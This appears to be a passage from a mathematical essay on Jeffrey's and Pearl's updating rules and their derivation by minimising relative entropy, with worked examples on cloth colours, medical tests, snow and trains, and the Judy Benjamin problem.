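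This version depends on relative entropy in a way that the original problem doesn't. With the new marginals as a constraint, minimising chi-squared divergence also gives Jeffrey's rule. But if you keep the likelihood above and replace KL(q‖P) in the free energy with chi-squared divergence, the probabilities of green, blue and violet are 0.52, 0.37 and 0.11. Rigidity still holds, because the likelihood is the same for every possibility in a cell, but these marginals are wrong. The likelihood ai/P(Ei) gives the right marginals only if the penalty for leaving the prior is relative entropy.

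A more serious limitation is that you need the new marginals to write down the likelihood. In an ordinary Bayesian problem, the likelihood comes from a model of how the evidence arises, and you use it to find the new probabilities. Here the shopkeeper first decides that green should have probability 0.70 and then derives from it a likelihood for green proportional to 7/3. Minimising the free energy then returns the same 0.70.

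The likelihood also depends on the prior. If a second shopkeeper had started with a probability of 0.60 for green and also ended up at 0.70, the likelihood value for green would be 7/6 instead of 7/3, even though both looked at the same cloth by the same candle. *Quantum Belief Characterization* (2026) makes a similar point about uncertain evidence in general: a distribution over observations is not objective data and has meaning only relative to what the person already believes.

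Statisticians often replace −log L in the free energy with another loss function and still call the result a posterior. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, separate belief posteriors, which are conditional probabilities from a joint model of states and data, from decision posteriors, which are distributions chosen because they do well by some criterion. They show that the result is a belief posterior only if the loss is the negative log of a likelihood, apart from its scale and a term that depends only on the data.

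One of their examples is a loss that looks like a negative log-likelihood but isn't one. Suppose you estimate the spread σ of n measurements that follow a bell curve around zero, using the sum of y²/(2σ²) over the measurements y as the loss. This sum omits the negative log-likelihood's n log σ term, so increasing σ always lowers the loss, whatever the measurements are.

Their condition has to hold for all the data that might have arrived. It is easy to meet for a single look at the cloth, since one can always invent an event whose probabilities given green, blue and violet are in the ratio 7/3 to 5/6 to 1/8. To meet it for every possible look, the shopkeeper would need a joint distribution over colours and looks before seeing the cloth. Jeffrey proposed his rule for people who have no such distribution. They can use the rewritten likelihood as a convenient way to calculate the answer, but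 it gives them no independent reason to accept that answer.

### Why minimise this quantity?

The optimisation account could still support Bayes' rule, and with it Jeffrey's, if there were a good reason to minimise free energy in particular. Zellner thought there was, based on a comparison of the information that goes into an update, from the prior and the likelihood, with the information that comes out. By his measure, the loss is KL(q‖q*), so only Bayes' rule loses no information.

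Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, reply that this uniqueness comes from Zellner's choice of measure. They point out that the measure assigns a loss of information even to a belief that is more concentrated around the truth than the posterior. Suppose a patient who tests positive really is sick. A doctor who assigns this a probability of 0.9 is closer to the truth than one who assigns the posterior probability of 0.486, but by Zellner's measure the first doctor has lost 0.39 nats of information. The criterion measures how far a belief departs from the Bayesian combination of prior and likelihood, so someone who doubts that Bayes' rule combines them correctly has no reason to accept it.

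The equal weighting of the two parts of the free energy also needs a defence. Strzalecki (2024), in *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating*, multiplies the likelihood term by λ and shows that the minimising distribution is then proportional to P(x)L(x)^λ. Only λ = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and minimisation alone doesn't require that value. After one positive test, the probability of disease is 0.183 if λ is 1/2 and 0.945 if λ is 2. Some statisticians recommend a λ below 1 when they don't trust their model, although psychologists who found people updating this way would call it a bias.

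McAlinn and Takanashi use a requirement close to Shore and Johnson's system independence to argue for relative entropy as the penalty for moving away from the prior. Their proof includes the mistaken claim that KL(q‖P) is the only f-divergence that adds up over independent problems; KL(P‖q) does too. The requirement still rules out KL(P‖q), as system independence does, but it doesn't determine λ.

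### What a restricted family does

In practice, variational inference gives up exactness to reduce computation. The cloth example is simple enough to show what can be lost. Suppose the shopkeeper considers only distributions that make colour and sale independent, so that the chance of a sale is the same for every colour. Neither the prior nor the distribution given by Jeffrey's rule has this property.

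If the colour probabilities are fixed at their new values, only the chance of a sale, s, is left to choose. The best s minimises the weighted average of the relative entropies from s to the old chances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, with weights 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. This gives s = 0.422, which is close to 0.4 because violet now has very little weight. Standard variational inference would let the colour probabilities vary as well, and violet would then drop below 0.05 because its old chance of a sale, 0.8, is far above s.

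| Distribution | Probability of violet | Probability of a sale | Chance of a sale if violet | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule | 0.050 | 0.420 | 0.800 | 0 |
| Best independent, colours fixed | 0.050 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.018 |
| Best independent, colours free | 0.036 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.016 |

The approximation gives an accurate overall probability of a sale, but it lowers the chance that violet cloth sells from 0.8 to about 0.42. The candlelight gave no evidence about that chance, so rigidity fails. The error would matter if the shopkeeper took the cloth outside and found that it was violet. Under Jeffrey's rule, the probability of selling it would then be 0.8, but a shopkeeper who had kept only the approximation would put it at about 0.42.

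Reversing the order of the relative entropy doesn't solve this. The independent distribution that minimises KL(J‖q), where J is the distribution given by Jeffrey's rule, exactly matches J's colour probabilities and its overall 0.42 chance of a sale. But because it treats colour and sale as independent, its chance of a sale given violet is also 0.42. To avoid this error, the shopkeeper needs a family that contains J. One such family keeps the old chance of a sale for each colour and varies only the colour probabilities, but choosing it means assuming rigidity at the outset.

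A still smaller family contains only distributions that make one possibility certain. The member with the lowest free energy makes the most probable possibility certain. For the cloth, that is "green, unsold", which has probability 0.42 under Jeffrey's rule, so the shopkeeper would conclude that the cloth certainly won't sell.

*Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) warns against a similar loss of information in medical AI systems that report only the most likely label. It proposes averaging the risk of a bad outcome given each possible condition, weighted by the system's probabilities for the conditions. This is Jeffrey's rule, so it relies on rigidity, which can fail. A scan could make a condition more probable and also show that this patient has a dangerous form of it. Good calibration wouldn't rule this out, because it requires only that the system's probabilities match how often the conditions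 occur.

### Two ways of averaging

Free energy is usually defined for one definite observation. When the evidence is a distribution t over observations, as with the two positive tests and one negative, free energy can be extended in at least two ways, which give different answers.

One way is to look for a single distribution q that does well on average across the observations. Let F(q, y) be the free energy of q when the observation is y. Its average is

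sum of t(y) F(q, y) = sum of t(y) KL(q‖P(·|y)) − sum of t(y) log P(y).

The last sum doesn't depend on q. Setting the derivative of the rest to zero shows that log q(x) must equal the average of log P(x|y), plus a constant. So q is a weighted geometric mean of the posteriors, rescaled to sum to 1:

q(x) is proportional to the product over y of P(x|y)^t(y).

In the medical example, the geometric mean of the posteriors is 0.109 for disease and 0.640 for health, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives a disease probability of 0.146. *Active Inference in String Diagrams* (2023), a mathematical treatment of a theory of perception and action, derives this formula and presents it as a third kind of update, alongside Pearl's and Jeffrey's.

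The other way is to fit a separate distribution to each observation and average the results using the weights t. The best fit to each observation is its own posterior, so the average is the 0.326 given by Jeffrey's rule. The weights affect only the average, not the individual fits. Bai, Buscemi and Scarani (2024), in *Quantum Bayes' rule and Petz transpose map from the minimum change principle*, likewise note that when a joint distribution is changed as little as possible, the best way to reason back from an observation to a hidden state is Bayes' rule, whatever the new marginals.

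The average free energy is 1.619 with separate fits and 1.908 with the best single q. Using Jeffrey's 0.326 as the single q gives 2.011, so Jeffrey's rule doesn't minimise the average free energy. The geometric mean gives the disease a lower probability than Jeffrey's rule does because relative entropy in the candidate-first order heavily penalises a q that gives much probability to a state that some observation makes very improbable. If the test never missed the disease, one negative among the results would force q to give the disease probability zero, while Jeffrey's rule, with the same false-positive rate, would still give 0.342.

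A single q can also give Jeffrey's rule if it is the second argument of the relative entropy instead of the first. The average of KL(P(·|y)‖q) is lowest when q is the ordinary weighted average of the posteriors, which is the maximisation step in Pinzón and Palamidessi's proof. In general, then, whether averaging relative entropies gives Jeffrey's rule depends on the order of the arguments, but on a partition both orders give it.

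Using Pearl's rule once for each test gave 0.642. You also get the figure of 0.146 if you first raise the product of the three likelihoods to the power 1/3. With the single q, the three results therefore count as evidence about one person, but together they have only the weight of one test.

*Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Conditioning* (Tolpin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) proposes the same averaged likelihood for cases where the data arrive as a distribution or a summary instead of individual results. It doesn't seem right for the three tests, whether one person took them or three people did. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) compares Jeffrey's rule with two other treatments of uncertain evidence in three experiments and finds that mistaking one type of evidence for another can change the conclusions. Each of these methods is optimal by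 some standard, so the choice between them has to depend on how the data arose.

### Does predictive coding favour Jeffrey's rule?

Predictive coding is the neuroscientific theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its picture of the world when the predictions fail. Jacobs suggested in 2021 that this theory favours Jeffrey's rule over Pearl's. The brain tries to reduce prediction error, and Jeffrey's rule, unlike Pearl's, never increases the divergence between the observed distribution and the prediction. He also argued that people, like Jeffrey's rule, are sensitive to the order of evidence. He left open whether experiments could distinguish the two rules in the brain.

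The argument from prediction error has a gap because, as Jacobs notes, free energy in predictive coding concerns single, definite observations. For these, Jeffrey's and Pearl's rules both reduce to ordinary conditioning, which *Partial Markov Categories* (2025) proves in a more general setting, so the standard theory gives no reason to prefer either. Jacobs's theorem extends the theory to distributions, but averaging the free energy over observations is at least as natural an extension, and it leads to the geometric mean of the posteriors.

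Reducing prediction error also doesn't single out Jeffrey's rule. In the medical example, Jeffrey's rule leaves a divergence of 0.24, while using Pearl's rule once for each test leaves only 0.01. Pearl's rule isn't guaranteed to reduce prediction error in general, but a brain that only minimized prediction error wouldn't stop at Jeffrey's answer. It would ignore the prior and move to the best-fitting probability of disease, 0.725.

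The argument from order is weaker still. When people receive a series of definite facts, Jeffrey's rule reduces to conditioning, which gives the same result in any order, so it can't explain order effects in such cases. Other rules can, including one that Strzalecki discusses, in which people raise the prior to some power other than 1 before multiplying it by the likelihood. At most, sensitivity to order is evidence that people don't always follow Bayes' rule.

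Jacobs's example shows why the question is hard to test. A teacher is pessimistic, neutral or optimistic, and expects better marks from the pupils when in a better mood. None of the pupils then scores above 5 out of 10. The table compares the teacher's mood under Jacobs's two rules and under the geometric mean.

| | Pessimistic | Neutral | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the marks | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
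| Pearl's rule, once | 0.258 | 0.542 | 0.201 |
| Jeffrey's rule | 0.249 | 0.503 | 0.249 |
| Geometric mean | 0.239 | 0.523 | 0.237 |

All three make the teacher gloomier by similar amounts, so only very precise measurements could distinguish them. Even if the differences were larger, an experimenter who knew only the prior and the final belief couldn't identify the rule, because Pearl's rule with a suitable likelihood can reproduce any update by Jeffrey's rule.

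A better experiment would show the same ambiguous stimulus to people with different priors. If they all ended up with the same probabilities for what they had observed, the stimulus would be supplying new marginals, as Jeffrey's rule requires. If everyone's odds instead changed by the same factor, the stimulus would be acting as a likelihood, as Pearl's rule requires.

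## In what sense did Jacobs and Stein derive the rule by variational inference?

Jacobs and Stein obtain Jeffrey's update by approximating a complicated distribution with a simpler one, which is variational inference in a broad sense. However, they approximate a distribution over groups of people, already conditioned on test results in the ordinary Bayesian way, rather than the prior. They also put the approximation second in the relative entropy. Standard variational inference puts it first, and their theorem is false in that order.

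### Conditioning a group

K people drawn at random from the population in the medical example, where 5% have the disease, each take the test once. The laboratory reports how many results were positive and how many were negative, but gives no names. What should you now believe about the group?

Suppose two people are tested, and one result is positive and the other negative. As before, the probability of disease is 0.486 for the person who tested positive and 0.0055 for the person who tested negative. The probability that both are sick is 0.486 × 0.0055, or about 0.003. You don't know who tested positive, but that doesn't affect the number of sick people.

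| Number of sick people | Before the results | After the results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9025 | 0.5107 |
| 1 | 0.0950 | 0.4866 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0027 |

The expected number of sick people is 0.4866 + 2 × 0.0027 = 0.492, so the expected proportion is 0.246. Jeffrey's rule gives the same figure, because half the results were positive and half were negative:

1/2 × 0.486 + 1/2 × 0.0055 = 0.246.

Jacobs and Stein's first theorem states that the two always agree. They prove it with category theory, but a short argument from expectations also works. Suppose n(y) of the K results were y. A person with result y is in state x with probability P(x|y), so the expected number of people in state x is the sum over y of n(y)P(x|y). Dividing by K turns n(y) into the observed frequency t(y) and gives Jeffrey's update J.

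The category theory also shows that conditioning the whole group on the anonymous results gives the same distribution over groups as conditioning each person on their own result and then removing the names.

By ordinary conditioning, the probability that a randomly chosen member of the group is sick is J. The argument so far uses no approximation or divergence.

### Replacing the group with one distribution

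Once the test results are in, you can't treat the two people as independent draws from one distribution, because one tested negative, which makes it very unlikely that both are sick. In the second theorem, Jacobs and Stein look for the single distribution from which K independent draws come closest to the updated joint distribution.

Let G be the distribution over groups after conditioning. For any candidate distribution Q over one person's states, let Q^K be the distribution over groups given by K independent draws from Q. By the theorem, KL(G‖Q^K) is smallest when Q is Jeffrey's update J.

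To prove it, take a group with g(x) members in each state x. Its probability under Q^K is the number of ways to order its members, times the product of Q(x)^g(x) over the states. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging over G replaces g(x) with its expected value. If m(x) is the expected proportion of the group in state x, then

KL(G‖Q^K) = constant − K × (sum over x of m(x) log Q(x)),

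where the constant doesn't depend on Q. The sum on the right equals the sum of m(x) log m(x) minus KL(m‖Q), so it is largest when Q = m. By the first theorem, m is J.

So the best fit is the distribution that matches the expected proportions. For two people with one result of each kind, it puts the probability of disease at 0.246. It preserves the expected number of sick people but not how that number varies. If the two people's states are drawn independently from it, both are sick with probability 0.061, more than 20 times the correct 0.0027.

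This derivation minimises a different quantity from the usual one, which considers only candidates with the new marginals and picks the one closest to the prior. Here the candidates' marginals are unconstrained, and the prior is already incorporated in G. The best candidate, J, doesn't reproduce the test results, since it gives a positive result a probability of 0.259 and half the results were positive.

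Jacobs and Stein's derivation has more in common with the maximisation step of EM, which Pinzón and Palamidessi use in their proof. Jacobs and Stein's second theorem is the same calculation applied to groups.

The matching of proportions also works for any distribution over groups, including one that leads to Pearl's rule. Suppose that one person took both tests, and represent this as a "group" of two copies of that person. Either both copies are sick or neither is. Ordinary conditioning gives "both sick" a probability of

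0.05 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.091,

which is also what Pearl's rule gives when applied once per test. The expected proportion of sick copies is then 0.091, so the best fit is 0.091 too. The approximation step therefore doesn't favour Jeffrey's rule over Pearl's. The difference comes from the assumption about who took the tests.

### What happens in the other order

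Jacobs and Stein open the section that proves this theorem by writing the divergence as KL(Q^K‖G), with the candidate first, but their lemma, theorem and proof all use KL(G‖Q^K). The two-person example shows that the opening must be a slip.

Let r be the candidate's probability of disease. Setting the derivative of KL(Q^K‖G) to zero gives

log(r/(1 − r)) + 0.741 + 3.767r = 0,

and the only solution is r = 0.189.

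| Probability of disease | Probability that both are sick | KL(G‖Q^K) | KL(Q^K‖G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.246 (Jeffrey's rule) | 0.061 | 0.069 | 0.149 |
| 0.189 | 0.036 | 0.088 | 0.117 |

Each candidate has the lower divergence in one of the two orders. In the candidate-first order, the candidate's own probabilities weight the logarithms, so making "both sick" much more likely than it is under G adds a lot to the divergence. Lowering r reduces this increase.

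For a test like this one, the disagreement shrinks as the group grows. With two positives and two negatives, the candidate-first minimum is 0.214, while Jeffrey's rule still gives 0.246. For large groups with the same proportions of positives and negatives, G concentrates on groups in which about 24.6% are sick. The divergence of any other fixed candidate then grows in proportion to K, while J's divergence stays bounded, so the candidate-first answer approaches J.

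But this holds only if no test result is conclusive. If the test never missed the disease, one negative result would prove that at least one member was healthy. G would then give "everyone is sick" a probability of zero, and any candidate with a positive probability of disease would have infinite divergence in the candidate-first order. The minimum would be at r = 0, however large the group and however many members tested positive.

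On a partition, the candidate-first order gives no answer at all. Suppose the shopkeeper has 20 pieces of cloth, and 14 turn out to be green, 5 blue and 1 violet, matching the candlelight probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The hidden state of each piece is its colour together with whether it will sell. G then allows only groups with exactly those colour counts. Every candidate gives some probability to drawing 20 pieces of a single colour, so they all have infinite divergence. In the candidate-second order, the minimum is Jeffrey's rule as usual. (If the state records only whether each piece will sell, the candidate-first divergence is finite again, because no colour settles that.)

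Jacobs and Stein can reasonably call their result variational inference, since they define variational inference as finding the distribution in some class that diverges least from a difficult one. The candidate usually goes first in the divergence because that order requires averages only under the simple candidate, and averages under the difficult target are normally hard to compute. That reason is also weak here, because the only averages needed under the target are the expected proportions, which the first theorem provides.

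We still have to choose the order of the divergence's arguments, and the natural reason to put the candidate second is that doing so preserves the expected proportions. Jeffrey's rule already gave those proportions without any divergence. The first theorem, which relies on ordinary conditioning, therefore supports the rule better than the second does.

### Two likelihoods

Jacobs and Stein also connect each rule with a likelihood, the probability of the whole set of results. Under the Jeffrey likelihood, every test is on a newly drawn person. Under the Pearl likelihood, you draw one person and test them K times. For one positive and one negative, in either order, the two are

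Jeffrey: 2 × 0.0925 × 0.9075 = 0.168,

Pearl: 2 × (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.099.

The Pearl likelihood is lower because mixed results are less likely from one person. Someone who tests positive once is more likely to be sick, and so more likely to test positive again. In his 2024 paper, Jacobs shows that for two different results, the Pearl likelihood minus the Jeffrey likelihood is twice the covariance between them. Here the covariance is about −0.034.

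The same distinction applies to text classification. Jacobs and Stein note that the multinomial naive Bayes classifier, a standard method for this task, uses the Pearl likelihood. It treats all the words in a document as evidence about one hidden category, just as all the tests can be evidence about one patient. Under the Jeffrey likelihood, each word would instead have its own separately drawn category.

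Each rule either raises its own likelihood or leaves it unchanged. In the two-test example, Jeffrey's rule raises the Jeffrey likelihood from 0.168 to 0.384, and applying Pearl's rule once per test raises the Pearl likelihood from 0.099 to 0.103.

Updating by one rule can lower the other rule's likelihood. Jacobs chose the numbers in his 2024 survey to show this. With two positives and a negative from the less specific test, an update by Pearl's rule lowers the Jeffrey likelihood from 0.312 to 0.308, and an update by Jeffrey's rule lowers the Pearl likelihood from 0.2858 to 0.2847. Three of the specialists in medical statistics combined the Jeffrey likelihood with Pearl's rule. The falls are tiny, but this combination is a mistake whatever the numbers, because the likelihood is for three people taking the tests and the update is for one.

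Jacobs and Stein also argue that Pearl's rule usually works in practice only for small amounts of data, because it multiplies one probability for every test and the products become too small to handle. This is a weak reason to prefer Jeffrey's rule, since a computer can add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, and the two rules are answers to different questions anyway.

### Does the rule describe a population?

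Jacobs and Stein base their contrast between individuals and populations on these results. They write that a couple of tests are enough to compute Pearl's answer for an individual, whereas Jeffrey's answer for a population "requires many tests". Jacobs later calls Pearl's approach clinical and Jeffrey's epidemiological.

The theorems support a narrower claim, that J describes a random member of the group that took the tests. They hold for a group of any size, including a single person with a single test, where Jeffrey's rule gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior. J does not describe the population from which the group came. The derivation takes the 5% prevalence as known and draws each person independently, so the next person from that population still has a 5% chance of being sick, whatever the earlier tests showed. Learning about the prevalence would require starting with a distribution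 over possible prevalences.

Their opening example doesn't fit the population reading either, because one person takes all three tests and the question is whether "this person" has the disease. That question calls for repeated use of Pearl's rule.

Jeffrey proposed the rule for a different kind of case, in which one person looks at one piece of cloth. The group arithmetic still works there. Of the 20 pieces described above, you would expect 14 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.8 = 8.4 to sell. If the shopkeeper's piece were drawn at random from those 20, its chance of selling would be 8.4/20 = 0.42, which is the value Jeffrey's rule gives.

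But the shopkeeper has seen only one piece. The 14 green pieces are just another way to write a degree of belief of 0.70, and they give no reason to hold it. The imaginary group is also constructed so that rigidity holds. Each green piece in it comes from the prior and is known only to be green, so its chance of selling must be 0.4. If the shopkeeper notices a finer weave in a real piece, that chance can change. The theorem shows that Jeffrey's rule is right if the new opinions are like those of someone who knows only the colour counts and picks a piece at random, but it can't show that a look by candlelight puts the shopkeeper in that position.

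Other authors use the same formula without a population. *Quantum Belief Characterization* treats the updated distribution as a doctor's current belief about one patient's diagnosis, and calls this Jeffrey's original interpretation. *Partial Markov Categories* says the rules differ because Jeffrey's takes a distribution over observations as evidence, while Pearl's takes a degree of support for each observation. That explanation covers both the cloth and the group of patients, so it is more general than the contrast between individuals and populations.

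Jacobs has not settled on one reading. In *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, he suggested that Jeffrey's rule is for correcting a belief and Pearl's for improving one. In the conclusion of their November 2023 paper, Jacobs and Stein say that it does not offer the definitive story about when to use which rule. In his April 2025 talk *Pearl's & Jeffrey's update rules in probabilistic learning*, Jacobs still described the matter as "Unclear!"

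In the talk's first example, a disease has a prevalence of 10%, and a doctor who reads one patient's test in bad light is only 80% sure that it is positive. Pearl's rule gives a 26% probability of disease and Jeffrey's gives 54%. Jacobs asks which the doctor should use. The 54% answer is correct if 80% is the doctor's final probability that the result is positive and looking at the test revealed nothing else about the patient. This holds even though there is only one patient and one test, for which the contrast between individuals and populations would point to Pearl's rule.

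## Does the principle extend beyond a single partition?

Jeffrey's rule updates on new probabilities for one partition at a time. But evidence may bear on two partitions, or it may change a conditional probability without giving new probabilities for any partition. Williams's principle of minimising relative entropy still gives an answer in these cases and includes Jeffrey's rule as a special case, which makes it a candidate for the general rule. Outside a single partition, however, minimising other divergences gives different answers, and some of the principle's own answers are hard to accept.

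### Two partitions

Suppose you are wondering whether it will snow tonight and whether your train will be late tomorrow. Your prior probabilities are as follows.

| | Late | On time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| No snow | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

You look at the sky and raise your probability for snow from 0.5 to 0.8. A railway worker's remark leads you to give a late train a probability of 0.3. If you see the sky first, Jeffrey's rule multiplies the probabilities of both outcomes with snow by 1.6 and both without snow by 0.4. This raises the probability of a late train from 0.5 to 0.68, because snow and delays tend to go together. The remark then lowers it to 0.3, which leaves "snow and late" with a probability of 0.282. If you hear the remark first, "snow and late" ends up with a probability of 0.505.

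| | Sky first | Remark first | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, late | 0.282 | 0.505 | 0.293 |
| Snow, on time | 0.350 | 0.295 | 0.507 |
| No snow, late | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.007 |
| No snow, on time | 0.350 | 0.181 | 0.193 |
| Total for snow | 0.632 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Total for a late train | 0.300 | 0.525 | 0.300 |

The distribution in the last column minimises relative entropy to the prior while keeping both new probabilities. The distributions in the other two columns keep only the later one.

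Diaconis and Zabell proved that the order makes no difference exactly when an update on either partition leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged, a condition they call Jeffrey independence. It always holds if the two partitions are independent under the prior. Here it fails in both directions, since updating on the sky alone raises the probability of a late train to 0.68 and updating on the remark alone lowers the probability of snow to 0.38.

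Some philosophers have seen the order effect as a defect, because the same evidence ought to lead to the same opinions whatever order it arrives in. Diaconis and Zabell reply that it is no real problem for the rule. Their reply is convincing because the figure of 0.3 allows for the snow you expect only if you arrive at it after seeing the sky. A remark that lowers your probability from 0.68 to 0.3 is stronger evidence than one that lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3, so the two orders involve different evidence.

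Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* traces this point to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who made it in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. New probabilities reflect all of your evidence, old and new, so Wagner isolates what the new evidence contributes by using the Bayes factor, the new odds between two propositions divided by the old odds.

When the sky comes first, it raises the odds on snow from 1 to 4, a Bayes factor of 4. The remark then lowers the odds on a late train from 0.68/0.32 to 0.3/0.7, a factor of 0.202. Applying the same factors in the opposite order gives a final table identical to the "sky first" column above. The remark lowers the probability of a late train from 0.5 to 0.168, which lowers the probability of snow from 0.5 to 0.301. The sky then multiplies the odds on snow by 4, which raises its probability to 0.632.

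In 2002, Wagner proved that if each piece of evidence has the same Bayes factors in both orders, the final distributions are the same. The converse also holds, provided that any two cells of one partition are both compatible with some cell of the other.

Jeffrey had hoped to use a simpler measure, the ratio of new to old probability, but applying it to a different prior can give a value above 1. In the sky-first order, the remark multiplies the probability of a punctual train by 0.7/0.32, or about 2.19. If you heard the remark first and applied that ratio to the prior probability of 0.5, you would get about 1.09. Wagner reports that Jeffrey fixed this by rescaling the results to sum to 1, but never discussed the fix in print.

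The philosopher Hartry Field's earlier proposal also used odds, but Field took his numbers to measure the direct effect of a sensory stimulus. Daniel Garber objected that someone who received the same stimulus repeatedly would then approach certainty. This is a good objection to Field's interpretation, since you may learn nothing from a second glance at the same sky. It doesn't affect the arithmetic, because such a glance has a Bayes factor of 1.

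Order effects are therefore no reason to reject Jeffrey's rule, but they do limit what its inputs can represent. A probability of 0.3 for a late train depends on what you believed when you judged it, so you can't apply it to another prior as if it were the evidence itself. You can apply Bayes factors and the likelihoods in Pearl's rule to another prior in this way.

### Keeping both new probabilities

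Sometimes you want both new probabilities to hold at the end. A statistician may have a sample table of age and job type, along with census totals for each age group and each type of job. No single application of Jeffrey's rule can match both sets of totals, but applying it to each set in turn, over and over, brings the table closer to matching both. This method, now called iterative proportional fitting, goes back to a 1940 paper by W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan.

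In the snow example, alternating the updates and starting with the sky gives "snow and late" a probability of 0.282 after one round, 0.292 after two and 0.293 after three. Starting with the remark gives 0.505, 0.320 and 0.295. With further rounds, both orders converge to the same limit.

Csiszár proved that the limit is the information projection, the distribution closest to the prior in relative entropy among those that satisfy every constraint. His theorem covers any finite number of linear constraints on a finite set of possibilities, provided that some distribution satisfies them all and assigns zero probability to every possibility with zero prior probability. Earlier proofs had also required every prior probability to be positive.

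The proof uses the version of Pythagoras' theorem that held in the cloth example. Let J be the information projection. Each step of the procedure moves from the current distribution to the closest one that satisfies a single constraint, and it reduces the relative entropy of J to the current distribution by exactly the size of the step. The steps therefore can't add up to more than KL(J‖P). In the snow example this bound is 0.573, and the first five steps measure 0.193, 0.302, 0.066, 0.010 and 0.001. Since the steps shrink to zero, the limit must satisfy both constraints. Csiszár also shows that no step changes which distribution is the information projection, so the limit must be J.

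The prior still matters at the end here, whereas repeating the update for the medical test eventually erased its influence. Before the evidence, the odds on a late train were 4 if it snowed and 1/4 if it didn't, a ratio of 16. Multiplying a whole row or column by one factor doesn't change that ratio, so it is still 16 in the limit. The procedure changes your probabilities for snow and for a delay, but it preserves this measure of how strongly the two are associated.

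But neither the procedure nor the principle determines whether both constraints should apply. If the railway worker had already seen the forecast, the remark might be a reason to doubt your reading of the sky. You would then have to decide whether 0.8 is still your probability for snow before using it as a constraint.

### Different divergences, different answers

On a single partition, every f-divergence with a strictly convex f leads to Jeffrey's rule. Diaconis and Zabell's Example 5.1 shows that different f-divergences can disagree under more complicated constraints. The snow table shows how far the answers can differ. All the candidates below give probability 0.8 to snow and 0.3 to a late train, so each is determined by the probability it gives to "snow and late".

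| Divergence minimised | Snow, late | No snow, late | Chance of a late train if no snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(Q‖P), candidate-first | 0.293 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| KL(P‖Q), candidate-second | 0.272 | 0.028 | 0.139 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.280 | 0.020 | 0.099 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |

Minimizing chi-squared divergence makes you certain that the train will be on time if it doesn't snow, although nothing you saw in the sky or heard in the remark ruled out a delay in that case. The two orders of relative entropy give answers to the same question that differ by a factor of four.

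One argument for the candidate-first answer is that it is the only one of the four that keeps the ratio of 16. That ratio seems natural to preserve if the sky and the remark gave you no information about how snow affects trains. But the evidence lowers the chance of a late train given snow from 0.8 to 0.366, so rigidity fails for the partition into snow and no snow. Someone might prefer to preserve another measure of the connection between snow and delays, and would then get a different table.

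### Judy Benjamin

Van Fraassen devised the best-known test of the principle, using a character from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin and her patrol get lost during war games. The area is divided into Blue territory, held by her own army, and Red territory, held by the other side. Each has a headquarters area and a Second Company area, and Judy gives a probability of 1/4 to being in each of the four areas. Her own headquarters then tells her by radio that the duty officer doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red headquarters area. The radio then goes dead. What probability should Judy now give to being in Blue territory?

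The natural first answer is 0.5, since the message seems to be only about where she would be if she were in Red. Jeffrey's rule can't be applied directly, because the message doesn't give a new probability to any particular proposition. *Learning From Conditionals* (Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2019) shows that the message can't be treated as a new probability for "Judy is not in Red or she is in a headquarters area" either. Suppose the officer had given even odds between the two Red areas. Judy already thought the odds were even, so she should change nothing. But that proposition had a prior probability of 0.75, and lowering it to 0.5 would change her opinions a great deal.

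To apply Williams's principle, let r be the new probability of Red and split the relative entropy into parts for Red and Blue, as in the derivation of Jeffrey's rule:

KL(Q‖P) = r log(r/0.5) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/0.5) + r × 0.131.

The number 0.131 is 0.75 log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.5), the relative entropy between her new and old opinions about where she would be if she were in Red. The corresponding term for Blue is zero, because the message doesn't require any change there and she keeps her old conditional probabilities.

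If the last term were absent, the minimum would be at r = 0.5. But that term gets smaller as r falls, because a change in Judy's opinions about Red counts for less if she thinks she is less likely to be there. Setting the derivative to zero gives

log(r/(1 − r)) = −0.131, so r = 0.467.

Judy's probability of being in Blue therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.533 (van Fraassen prints 0.532). Leaving it at 0.5 would give a relative entropy of 0.0654, only slightly above the minimum of 0.0633. But the principle requires the minimum, so Judy must become slightly more confident that she is on friendly ground.

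With the candidate second, the corresponding formula is

KL(P‖Q) = 0.5 log(0.5/r) + 0.5 log(0.5/(1 − r)) + 0.5 × 0.144.

Here 0.144 is again a relative entropy between her old and new opinions about Red, but it is now weighted by the old probability of Red. Since r doesn't affect the last term, the minimum is at r = 0.5 and Judy's probability for Blue stays the same.

Eva and colleagues prove that, for any prior and any new conditional probability strictly between 0 and 1, minimising KL(P‖Q) leaves the probability of the condition, here "Judy is in Red", unchanged. The other f-divergences they examine generally change it, by different amounts.

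| Divergence minimised | Blue | Red headquarters | Red Second Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(Q‖P), candidate-first | 0.533 | 0.351 | 0.117 |
| KL(P‖Q), candidate-second | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.517 | 0.362 | 0.121 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 |

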